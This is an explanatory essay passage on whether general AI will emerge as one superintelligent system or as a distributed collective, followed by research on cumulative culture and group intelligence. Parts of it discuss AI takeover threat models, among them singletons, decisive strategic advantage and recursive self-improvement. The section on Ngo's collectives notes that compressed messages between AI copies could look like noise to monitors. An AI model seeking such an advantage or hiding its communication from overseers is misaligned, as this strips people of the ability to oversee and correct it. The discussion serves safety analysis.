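# Will general AI arrive as one superintelligent system or as a distributed collective?

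## What are the two pictures of how general AI could arrive?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a person can do. Researchers have argued for decades about when it might exist, and they also disagree about what form it will take. In the single-system picture, general AI first arrives as one highly capable system, which may then become far more capable than any other. In the distributed picture, it first arrives as the joint capability of many systems, people and institutions. Which picture is closer to the truth affects how fast capabilities could grow and what safety researchers should work on. The dispute is hard to state exactly because "one AI" can mean one trained system, one running program, one owner or one goal.

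### Basic terms

A model is a trained system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An instance is one running copy of the model. A developer can run many instances with the same weights at once, each working on its own conversation or task without access to the others unless someone connects them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. For example, it might run a program, read the error message, edit the code and try again.

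This kind of copying has no human parallel. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a developer can copy an AI's memory along with its code. A company could have one instance spend a day learning its accounts, then start five hundred more that already have that knowledge.

The same report places AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive work, but writers differ over which people to compare it with. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares it with the best individual human minds, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem, using only 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence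 to solve it for them. A superintelligent system would reliably beat them and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Genewein and colleagues set the bar this high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, and they allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances.

### The single-system picture from Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the single-system picture in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control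 it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good wrote about a single machine, but his argument applies to any designer that is better than people at designing AI, including an organisation. A laboratory staffed by ten thousand AI systems, none of them remarkable alone, could also design better AI systems, which would start the loop that later writers call recursive self-improvement.

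Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The essay lists four routes, though people often remember it as a forecast about a single machine. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought the worldwide internet was moving fastest of the projects he recommended for amplifying human intelligence, and that it might get there "before anything else".

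Vinge also distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs very fast, while strong superhumanity requires a different kind of mind. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind, which might never produce one human insight even after a thousand years of very fast thought. Strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge suggested that people might one day need rules for telling self from other based on the bandwidth of the connection between them. By that standard, the number of minds in a network depends on how closely its parts communicate, and it can change from one hour to the next.

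Bostrom's book turned these ideas into three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are vastly smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

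A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything existing today, across many general domains. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century because modern humanity already comes close to qualifying when compared with the ice-age world of the Pleistocene, since which the population has grown at least a thousandfold. Companies come closer to this form of superintelligence than to the other two, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, although Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. To show what would qualify, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive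 at once.

A reader of Grace's post objected to that example. Far more people do science now than in Newton's day, but the reader argued that major discoveries have not increased to match, because a scientific field can absorb and act on only so many findings. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the historical record, and under either one MegaEarth's output would probably grow by much less than a factor of a million.

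Bostrom thought quality superintelligence was probably the most capable of the three forms, because collectives do badly at problems where everything depends on everything else. In his example, an office building full of hack writers would not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. Collectives do well when a problem splits into parts that separate workers can solve and check independently, as in building a space shuttle or running a restaurant chain. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, and that a collective could become a single unified mind if its members were integrated enough. He expected that better networks and organisations of people would mostly play a supporting role on the way to machine superintelligence.

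Grace also argued that collectives need tasks that can be divided, must spend resources on communication between their parts, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as one mind of comparable total speed. So a comparable speed superintelligence should do at least as well at anything a collective can do. Groups do benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently, but Grace answered that one fast system could take different approaches at different times. That reply assumes the system can vary its approach, which would need to be tested for any particular AI model. The comparison also assumes the speed is achievable, but a developer who cannot make a model think ten times faster may still be able to run ten copies of it.

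### The singleton

The three forms leave open who is in charge. To describe that, writers on the single-system picture borrow the term "singleton" from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else could also be one.

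Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Like a liberal democracy, it can contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals. Billions of AI systems under one effective world authority would form a singleton, but a single AI system far more capable than any other would not if governments could still switch it off.

The usual link between the two ideas is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor override all others. An actor with such a lead in AI could stop rivals from catching up and become the top decision-maker. Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some sort. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers fail to solve together. But if it went wrong, no outside power would remain to overtake it, intervene or take in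 its refugees. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the eventual outcome, so general AI could start out under the control of many actors and still lead to a singleton decades later, or arrive as one system and never produce one.

### The distributed picture

The distributed picture starts from the observation that people achieve most things together, and extends it to machines. It has several forerunners. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* in the 1980s that a single human mind is made up of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to have the same structure, with some very competent components. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, developed the idea of a "global brain", in which people, computers and the links between them come to work as a nervous system for the planet. More recent versions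 concern AI products and agents. Eric Drexler models general AI as a collection of specialised services, while "patchwork AGI" refers to general capability that exists in a network of agents although no single agent has it.

Advocates of the distributed picture sometimes accuse the other side of ignoring society. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog reply to Bostrom, says *Superintelligence* gives the impression of viewing human intelligence only as a property of individuals. It objects that individual and collective intelligence are hard to separate, and that any AI will operate at the scale of a society and interact with human intelligence there. The objection is fair, but the impression is not quite accurate. Bostrom wrote that technological civilisation would be impossible without humanity's massive advantage in collective intelligence. He argues that this advantage cannot fully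 explain human abilities, since ants have orderly societies and small isolated bands of hunter-gatherers show many distinctly human abilities. He attributes much of human ability to features of the human brain. The two sides therefore have an empirical disagreement about how much of human ability each factor explains.

### Four ways to count

Someone who asks whether general AI will be one thing or many might be counting any of four things: trained models (distinct sets of weights); running instances; organisations that can direct, change or stop the system; or separate goals being pursued. These four numbers can vary independently, as four cases show.

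| Case | Trained models | Running instances | Organisations in control | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model serving everyone | One | Millions | One developer; users direct their own instances | As many as the users bring, within limits from training |
| Thousands of copies of one model on one task | One | Thousands | One | One |
| An automated firm | One or a few | Thousands or more | The firm, plus any developer whose models it rents | One on paper, perhaps more in practice |
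| An open market of agents from many developers | Many | Millions | Many | Many, often in conflict |

A popular chatbot comes close to the top row. It looks like one AI if you count models or owners, but like many if you count goals, because one instance may be drafting a landlord's letter while another drafts the tenant's reply.

Whether a team of copies like the one in the second row counts as one system or many depends on how it is described, and Genewein and colleagues do both. Their definition of superintelligence allows one system to be millions of instances, but their chapter on how superintelligence might emerge from groups of agents includes, as an extreme case, a group made up only of copies of a single agent.

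One difficulty with the automated firm is that its beliefs and aims may differ from those of its members. Philosophers who study group agency argue that this can happen in well-organised groups, and Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to companies staffed entirely by AI. They add that such a company could be much more centralised than a human one. Human firms need layers of management because no chief executive can talk to every employee. An AI chief executive more or less could, so the firm would behave more like one mind, despite its many members.

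In the open market, agents from different owners trade, bid and contract with one another, coordinating largely through prices. Even this market could have many owners and goals but very few sets of weights, since a hundred competing companies might all rent the same two or three models.

### Many copies of one general system

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described the most important in-between case in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). A "collective AGI" consists of many AIs that work together much as people do, each generally intelligent on its own. Ngo expected developers either to train many agents together from the start, or to train a single AGI, copy it many times to get more work done, and connect the copies so that they can share what they learn. He compared this to human history, in which humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of people went through cultural evolution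 together and became far more capable as a group, not because any individual was clever enough to take over the world.

Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from two other arrangements with many parts. A single AGI may contain modules, but developers train them together toward one objective, and no module is general. Drexler's services are also specialized. The members of a collective AGI, by contrast, are fairly similar, perhaps identical at the start, and any of them can take on any role. Each might also have large-scale goals of its own.

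To see whether this matters for safety, Ngo compared a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level intellectual work. People might find the collective easier to understand, because its members have to pass messages in some standard language, and developers could limit the bandwidth to keep those messages simple. A reader replied that limiting bandwidth could backfire, since well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decode them. A collective can also reorganise itself more easily than a single system can rebuild its modules, but the modules probably work together more efficiently. As an analogy, Ngo said that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

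A single system is easier to retrain, because its developers can train it on a new objective in the same way as on the old one. In a collective, they have to work out which member deserves credit for a joint result, and an agent that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt its partners, lower the group's reward and so learn to stop trying. Ngo was least sure how the two compare on goals. A collective may pursue any one aim less single-mindedly, because its members pull in different directions. But rivalry between members could also push the whole group toward dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo concluded that how developers train the individual members matters more than whether there is one system or many, and that for a given training method it is unclear which to prefer.

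The reader who objected to limits on bandwidth also doubted that there is a real division between one AI and many, and listed degrees of sameness. Two running AIs might be identical down to the last bit, share weights and part of their memory, share weights but no memory, have weights descended from a common ancestor through further training, or have different designs altogether. The reader proposed two tests for having more than one AI. The first is whether the parts have different final goals, so that each has to treat the others as players in a game. The second is whether each part would keep pursuing goals if someone cut every cable between them. The tests give different results for the second row of the table. A thousand copies working on one task share a goal, so they are one AI by the first test, but each could carry on alone if someone cut the cables, so they are many by the second.

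### Which counts matter for what

The number of instances determines how much work can be done in parallel. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for each instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people alive. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level instances would amount to superintelligence, even if no single instance was more capable than a person.

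The number of models affects capability in a different way. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far copies of one model, given different instructions, can reproduce the gain from specialisation. The number of organisations affects who can build on a discovery, since a firm shares results among its own instances more readily than with a competitor. None of these counts measures the strength of the individual model, which decides the outcome on problems that can't be split into parts.

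Safety depends more on the number of organisations and goals. If one organisation controls the leading system, its decisions and mistakes have enormous consequences, but regulators have at least one place to apply a rule. If hundreds of organisations control such systems, a single failure need not be fatal, but any one of them can ignore a precaution that the rest observe. The number of goals determines whether the main worry is one wrong aim pursued everywhere or conflict among many aims. The number of models matters too, because all instances of a model share the flaws in its weights, so a thousand instances set to check one another may all miss the same thing. The number of instances mostly determines how much activity people have to monitor.

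Advocates of both pictures can accept that general AI will run as a very large number of instances. They disagree about how many models, owners and goals there will be, and about whether any one model will be general alone. The strong form of the single-system picture predicts that one model, or one developer's line of models, will be general by itself and far ahead of the rest, with one organisation controlling it and one set of goals. The distributed picture predicts that general capability will first appear across many models with many owners and purposes. Ngo's collective would have one model and many instances if developers made it by copying a single AGI, but it could have many models if they trained its members together from the start. The number of goals would depend on how they trained those members.

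## How much of human intelligence is held in culture rather than in individual brains?

Even isolated hunter-gatherers, whom Bostrom cites as evidence for the importance of the brain, inherit tools, hunting methods and plant lore, so their abilities reflect their ancestors' discoveries as well as their own brains. Anthropologists call this inheritance cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows over generations because people add to what they learn from others. Researchers broadly agree that humans depend on it far more than other apes do, but they disagree about which mental abilities make it possible, how much individual reasoning it requires, and whether larger populations accumulate more of it.

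### The collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people outperform other apes mainly because they inherit and recombine what others worked out, and that people without the right inherited knowledge are often helpless. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in inland Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers later prepared nardoo themselves but apparently left out some of the steps, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

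Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend the argument from survival to invention. They describe a society as a "collective brain" and argue that an innovation no more depends on a heroic genius than a thought depends on one particular neuron. They argue that new ideas come mostly from luck, small improvements, and combinations of previously separate ideas. The microwave oven began with luck, when Percy Spencer noticed that radar equipment had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. The light bulb came from small improvements, since at least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace combined existing ideas. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on natural history, and both had travelled widely among islands, which makes it less surprising that both arrived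 at natural selection.

These are selected cases, and Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody has measured how often each process occurs in a random sample of inventions. Individuals also contributed in these cases. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised what had happened because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. More systematic evidence comes from cities, where the numbers of patents and inventors rise faster than the population. This fits the thesis, but cities also attract inventive people, which would produce the same pattern.

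Muthukrishna and Henrich use culture to explain why the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a larger brain needs more food. They propose that brains grew because they could store useful knowledge, such as how to cook or dig up tubers, and that this knowledge supplied the extra calories. In their simulations, brains and culture make each other grow only under a narrow set of conditions. Individuals have to copy accurately and live in sociable groups. It also helps if their ancestors were already good at learning on their own, because otherwise there is little worth copying, so individual intelligence still matters in their thesis, especially at the start.

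### Toddlers and apes

If humans are specialised for learning from others, young children should do better than apes on social tasks before they do better on other tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests involved copying a solution, using cues such as pointing, and judging what another individual was trying to do.

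On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68 percent of trials, and orangutans on about 59 percent. On the social tests, children succeeded on about 74 percent and both ape species on 33 to 36 percent. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social test in which an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children followed the example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

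If the children had more general intelligence, they should have led on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues therefore favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans have special social skills, present early in life, for exchanging knowledge within a group. Adults' superior physical reasoning would then come largely from what they learn through those skills.

The experiment supports the first half of that hypothesis better than the second. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a tie on the physical tests means toddlers had already reached the level of much older apes. By the time children move ahead, their brains have matured and they have absorbed years of culture, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. The demonstrators were also human, so the children had the advantage of learning from their own species.

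Later work raised doubts about how finely the tests measure ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and found results largely comparable to those of apes, although apes have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also matched great apes on similar tests. Either brain size matters less than most researchers assume, or the tests fail to measure some of what larger brains can do. In the second case, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tests could hide a real difference. The children's lead on the social tests is too large to be explained by imprecise measurement.

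### The Tasmanian model

A population that is good at copying can still lose knowledge, because every copy loses something and people can forget faster than they discover. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) worked out when knowledge should accumulate and when it should decline, and applied the result to Tasmania.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once had more kinds of tool. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared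 about 3,500 years ago. Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, and attributes the difference in tools to the number of people who could learn from one another.

In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most end up less skilled than this expert. A typical learner falls short by an amount *a*, and *b* measures the spread of the learners' results. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high skill, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment.

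The change in average skill from one generation to the next has two parts. Copying the expert raises the average, because the expert is better than the average person. For a Gumbel distribution, the expected gap between the best of N people and the average is b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying errors lower the average. The most common result falls short of the expert by *a*, but the long tail of good results pulls the mean up by 0.577b, so the mean loss is a − 0.577b. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's equation:

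Change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when ln N = a/b − 0.577. The critical number of learners is therefore:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 7, the critical number is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Average skill rises when there are more learners than that and falls when there are fewer. This number includes only people who might learn the skill, not the whole population. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He left out children and older people, then halved the number of remaining adults because men and women did different work, which left 800 learners. By the same proportions, 616 learners implies a population of about 3,000.

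The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table applies Henrich's equation to four levels of difficulty, with changes in skill given in multiples of b.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
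| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

When the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decline instead of improving, while one with a ratio of 5 still improves, but more slowly. Isolation should therefore damage difficult crafts and spare simple ones. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer over the same millennia that bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why a lost skill might not return. A gifted individual could reinvent it, but with too few learners it would fade again within a few generations.

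Because the equation depends on the logarithm of N, population growth brings diminishing returns. Raising the ratio by one multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. Better teaching can substitute for more people. If it lowers a skill's ratio from 8 to 7, a population can sustain the skill with 616 learners instead of 1,674. Muthukrishna and Henrich later generalised the three quantities into three influences on innovation: how many people someone can learn from (N), how accurately they copy (a), and how much their attempts differ (b). Writing, for example, improves accuracy, and tolerance of unusual behaviour increases variety. In the model, variety helps even though most deviations are mistakes, because the next generation copies only the best result.

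Henrich compared Tasmania with other places to test whether climate could explain its simple toolkit. Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, is colder, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They had bows, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off Australia's tropical north coast, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology among 23 foraging groups. These comparisons suggest that climate isn't the whole explanation, but they don't confirm the equation. Henrich did not measure *a* or *b* for any real tool, and hoped experimental archaeologists would.

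### Experiments on learning in groups

Laboratory experiments can test the mechanism directly, because researchers decide how many people each participant can learn from. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own versions over many rounds and could copy other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved on it more often, and were more likely to retain both skills.

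In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues arranged participants in chains of ten "generations", where people learned from either one or five members of the previous generation. In the first experiment, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Performance improved steadily down the chain when participants had five teachers, but not when they had one. The second experiment started with people trained to tie a complicated set of knots, to imitate a society of experts that suddenly becomes isolated. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with a single teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, every participant with five teachers outperformed every participant with one.

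Muthukrishna and Henrich report that people with five others to learn from learned mainly from the most successful one but also took techniques from the next best. In the 2004 model, each learner copies only one person, so learners can't combine techniques from different people. Combining them gives larger groups a second advantage, besides their better chance of containing an exceptional expert.

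The advantage of larger groups depends on the task. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen pioneered the method with small groups who built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and designs improved as new members replaced old ones. But when they tested group size in 2010, larger groups did no better. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute such results to tasks that are simple enough to learn from one person, which their theory allows for. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, how much of an item's recipe players could see also strongly affected how much knowledge accumulated. Some players saw the full recipe and could easily reproduce the item, while others had to guess the missing steps.

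These experiments are good evidence that access to more people helps a group preserve and improve difficult skills. However, they lasted only hours, and their participants could already read, reason about instructions and use computers. Comparing one teacher with five is also very different from comparing populations of one thousand and four thousand, where most people never meet. More connection can even be harmful if everyone copies the same person and variety disappears. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect that there is an optimal level of connection, though they think real societies are still below it.

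### The dispute over population size

By the 2010s, archaeologists were using population size to explain both lost technologies and sudden advances. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argued that neither the models nor the evidence justified these explanations. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016).

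Part of the dispute concerns how people learn. In Henrich's model, everyone copies the most skilled person, but in small societies children learn many skills from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues found that the effect of population size vanishes if everyone learns only from a parent, or if everyone copies the most common method. Henrich and colleagues answered that the 2004 paper had already accounted for learning from parents. If a fraction p of learning comes from the most skilled person and the rest from parents, skill changes at p times the original rate, but the critical population size stays the same as long as p is above zero.

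Field studies suggest that p is above zero. Henrich and colleagues describe children learning the basics at home and later turning to experts who are clearly better than their parents. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, report learning most skills from their parents, but boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. The reply therefore refutes the claim that parental learning removes the effect. It does not show that the critical number is right, because the extended equation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents.

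Vaesen and colleagues also objected that a shrinking population can do other things besides adopt simpler tools. In their example, a community that caught 100 fish a day with nets loses some of its best net-makers and now catches 90. It might practise more, trade, eat other foods, or carry on as before because it has fewer people to feed. The model leaves out these options, so even if its equation were correct, archaeologists could not use it to work out which tools a real community gave up.

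On Tasmania itself, the critics have the stronger argument. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, and they passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. Henrich's model predicts instead that the hardest skills disappear first. Other apparent losses are uncertain. Henrich's original paper reported that Tasmanians gave up fishing about 3,800 years ago, but noted an archaeologist's suggestion that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on one case.

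Wider comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Two found that population size mattered, one covering ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other covering small-scale food producers on several continents. The other six found no effect of population size once they took the rival explanations into account, and most of them pointed to environmental risk. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had also obtained positive results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more kinds of tool and more complex tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions the possibility that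 population size predicts toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies measured the wrong population. Their theory concerns everyone who shares information, which can include many neighbouring groups, but the studies used the census size of a single group. The bow and arrow, for instance, reached prehistoric Texas from elsewhere in North America, so the population of Texas is a poor measure of how many people contributed to it. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody can measure the relevant population independently, supporters can explain away any negative result by saying that the group had more contacts than the census showed. Measuring it is difficult even in principle. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that the effective size depends on how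 people learn and how their networks are arranged. For example, a thousand people who all copy one teacher may preserve much less variety than a thousand who copy many.

The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. In Henrich's model, a tool is more complex if it is harder to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defined complexity by how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another, and found that population size then matters much less. Henrich and colleagues responded that the effect still appears in that model when learners copy the best person. Larger populations therefore accumulate more under some plausible conditions, and experiments have produced the effect, but the archaeological record does not show that population size was usually the main cause of technological change.

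### How much understanding does invention need?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker argues that humans evolved to survive by working out cause and effect. Plants and animals evolve their defences slowly, but people can devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Language and cooperation evolved together with this ability, because people can share knowledge, such as how to make a trap, without losing it themselves. Pinker accepts that culture matters, so the disagreement is over whether it grew mainly because people understood their problems or because they kept whatever happened to work.

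Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person. The average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154.

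The wheels improved greatly between the first generation of students and the fifth, but the students' understanding of them did not. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Two things matter in the design, how close the weights sit to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies, but most theories were wrong or covered only one of them. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because the theory led them to try a narrower range of designs.

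*Scientific American* also quoted a sceptic, Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. He admired the experiment but argued that it did not refute the cognitive niche hypothesis, because imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students mostly avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every respect, so they were not moving the weights at random. Their intuitions narrowed the search, and copying preserved what they found. The task was also unusually favourable to improvement without understanding, since students could see from a clock exactly how well each design had done. Someone who changes the recipe for a medicine or a glue may wait weeks for an ambiguous result, so an idea about causes is more useful there.

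François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud make a stronger claim for individual ability in *The elephant in the room* (2020). They argue that cumulative technology originates in technical reasoning, the non-social ability to work out how objects and materials act on one another. They think teaching and insight into other minds speed up the process but do not create it. Even copying draws on technical reasoning, because a person who watches someone make a bow has to understand something about tension and wood to reproduce it. There is some evidence that people have such an ability without being taught. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, children used tools in ways seen among wild chimpanzees and orangutans without being shown how.

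That finding concerns simple tools, which one individual can invent from scratch, while the collective brain thesis concerns tools that no individual could. The two sides partly explain different things. Technical reasoning helps explain where new variants come from and why people can copy them, while transmission explains how thousands of small changes accumulate in one object. *Not by transmission alone* similarly criticizes research on cultural evolution for concentrating on how inventions spread and paying much less attention to where they come from.

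### Why there is no percentage

The share of human intelligence held in culture can't be given as a number, because culture also changes the brains that carry it. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a collective brain makes its members more capable by giving them number systems, writing and concepts that they use when thinking alone. By one estimate they cite, the average American's vocabulary is about ten times as large as that of a person in a small-scale society. They also use culture to explain the sharp rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, which was too fast for genetic change to explain. A test of one person's reasoning therefore partly measures what that person's society has taught, and researchers cannot raise children without culture to find out what would remain.

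The evidence shows that human technology contains more knowledge than any individual could rediscover in a lifetime, that people can improve a tool without being able to explain why it works, and that two-year-olds are far better than apes at learning from a human demonstrator. It does not show that human brains are otherwise ordinary. No other ape has built up anything comparable, and it is still unknown whether the decisive difference was a talent for learning from others, a talent for technical reasoning, or both.

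## When does a group count as one intelligence, and one model as a group?

A society can hold more knowledge than any of its members without being a single mind. Whether a group counts as one intelligence depends on the standard, and researchers have proposed several. Psychologists look for a general level of ability that a group shows across many tasks. Philosophers ask whether a group can reach judgements that its members reject, and computer scientists have worked out when several agents behave like one agent with one goal. A group can meet one of these standards and fail another. We can also ask whether a single AI model counts as a group, because some models write out their reasoning in what looks like a conversation between several people.

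### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence or *g*, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in a set of test scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) ran two studies with 699 people to look for a similar factor in groups, which they called *c*.

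In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Their tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each member took an individual intelligence test, and each group finished by playing checkers against a computer. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.28 on average. The largest factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores and the next largest for 18 percent. A group's score on the largest factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence score of its members correlated with that result at only 0.18, and the score of its highest-scoring member at 0.13.

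The figure of 43 percent sounds more impressive than it is, because every set of scores has a largest factor. If *k* tasks have nothing in common, each factor accounts for 1/*k* of the variation, which is 20 percent for five tasks. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor accounts for this share:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

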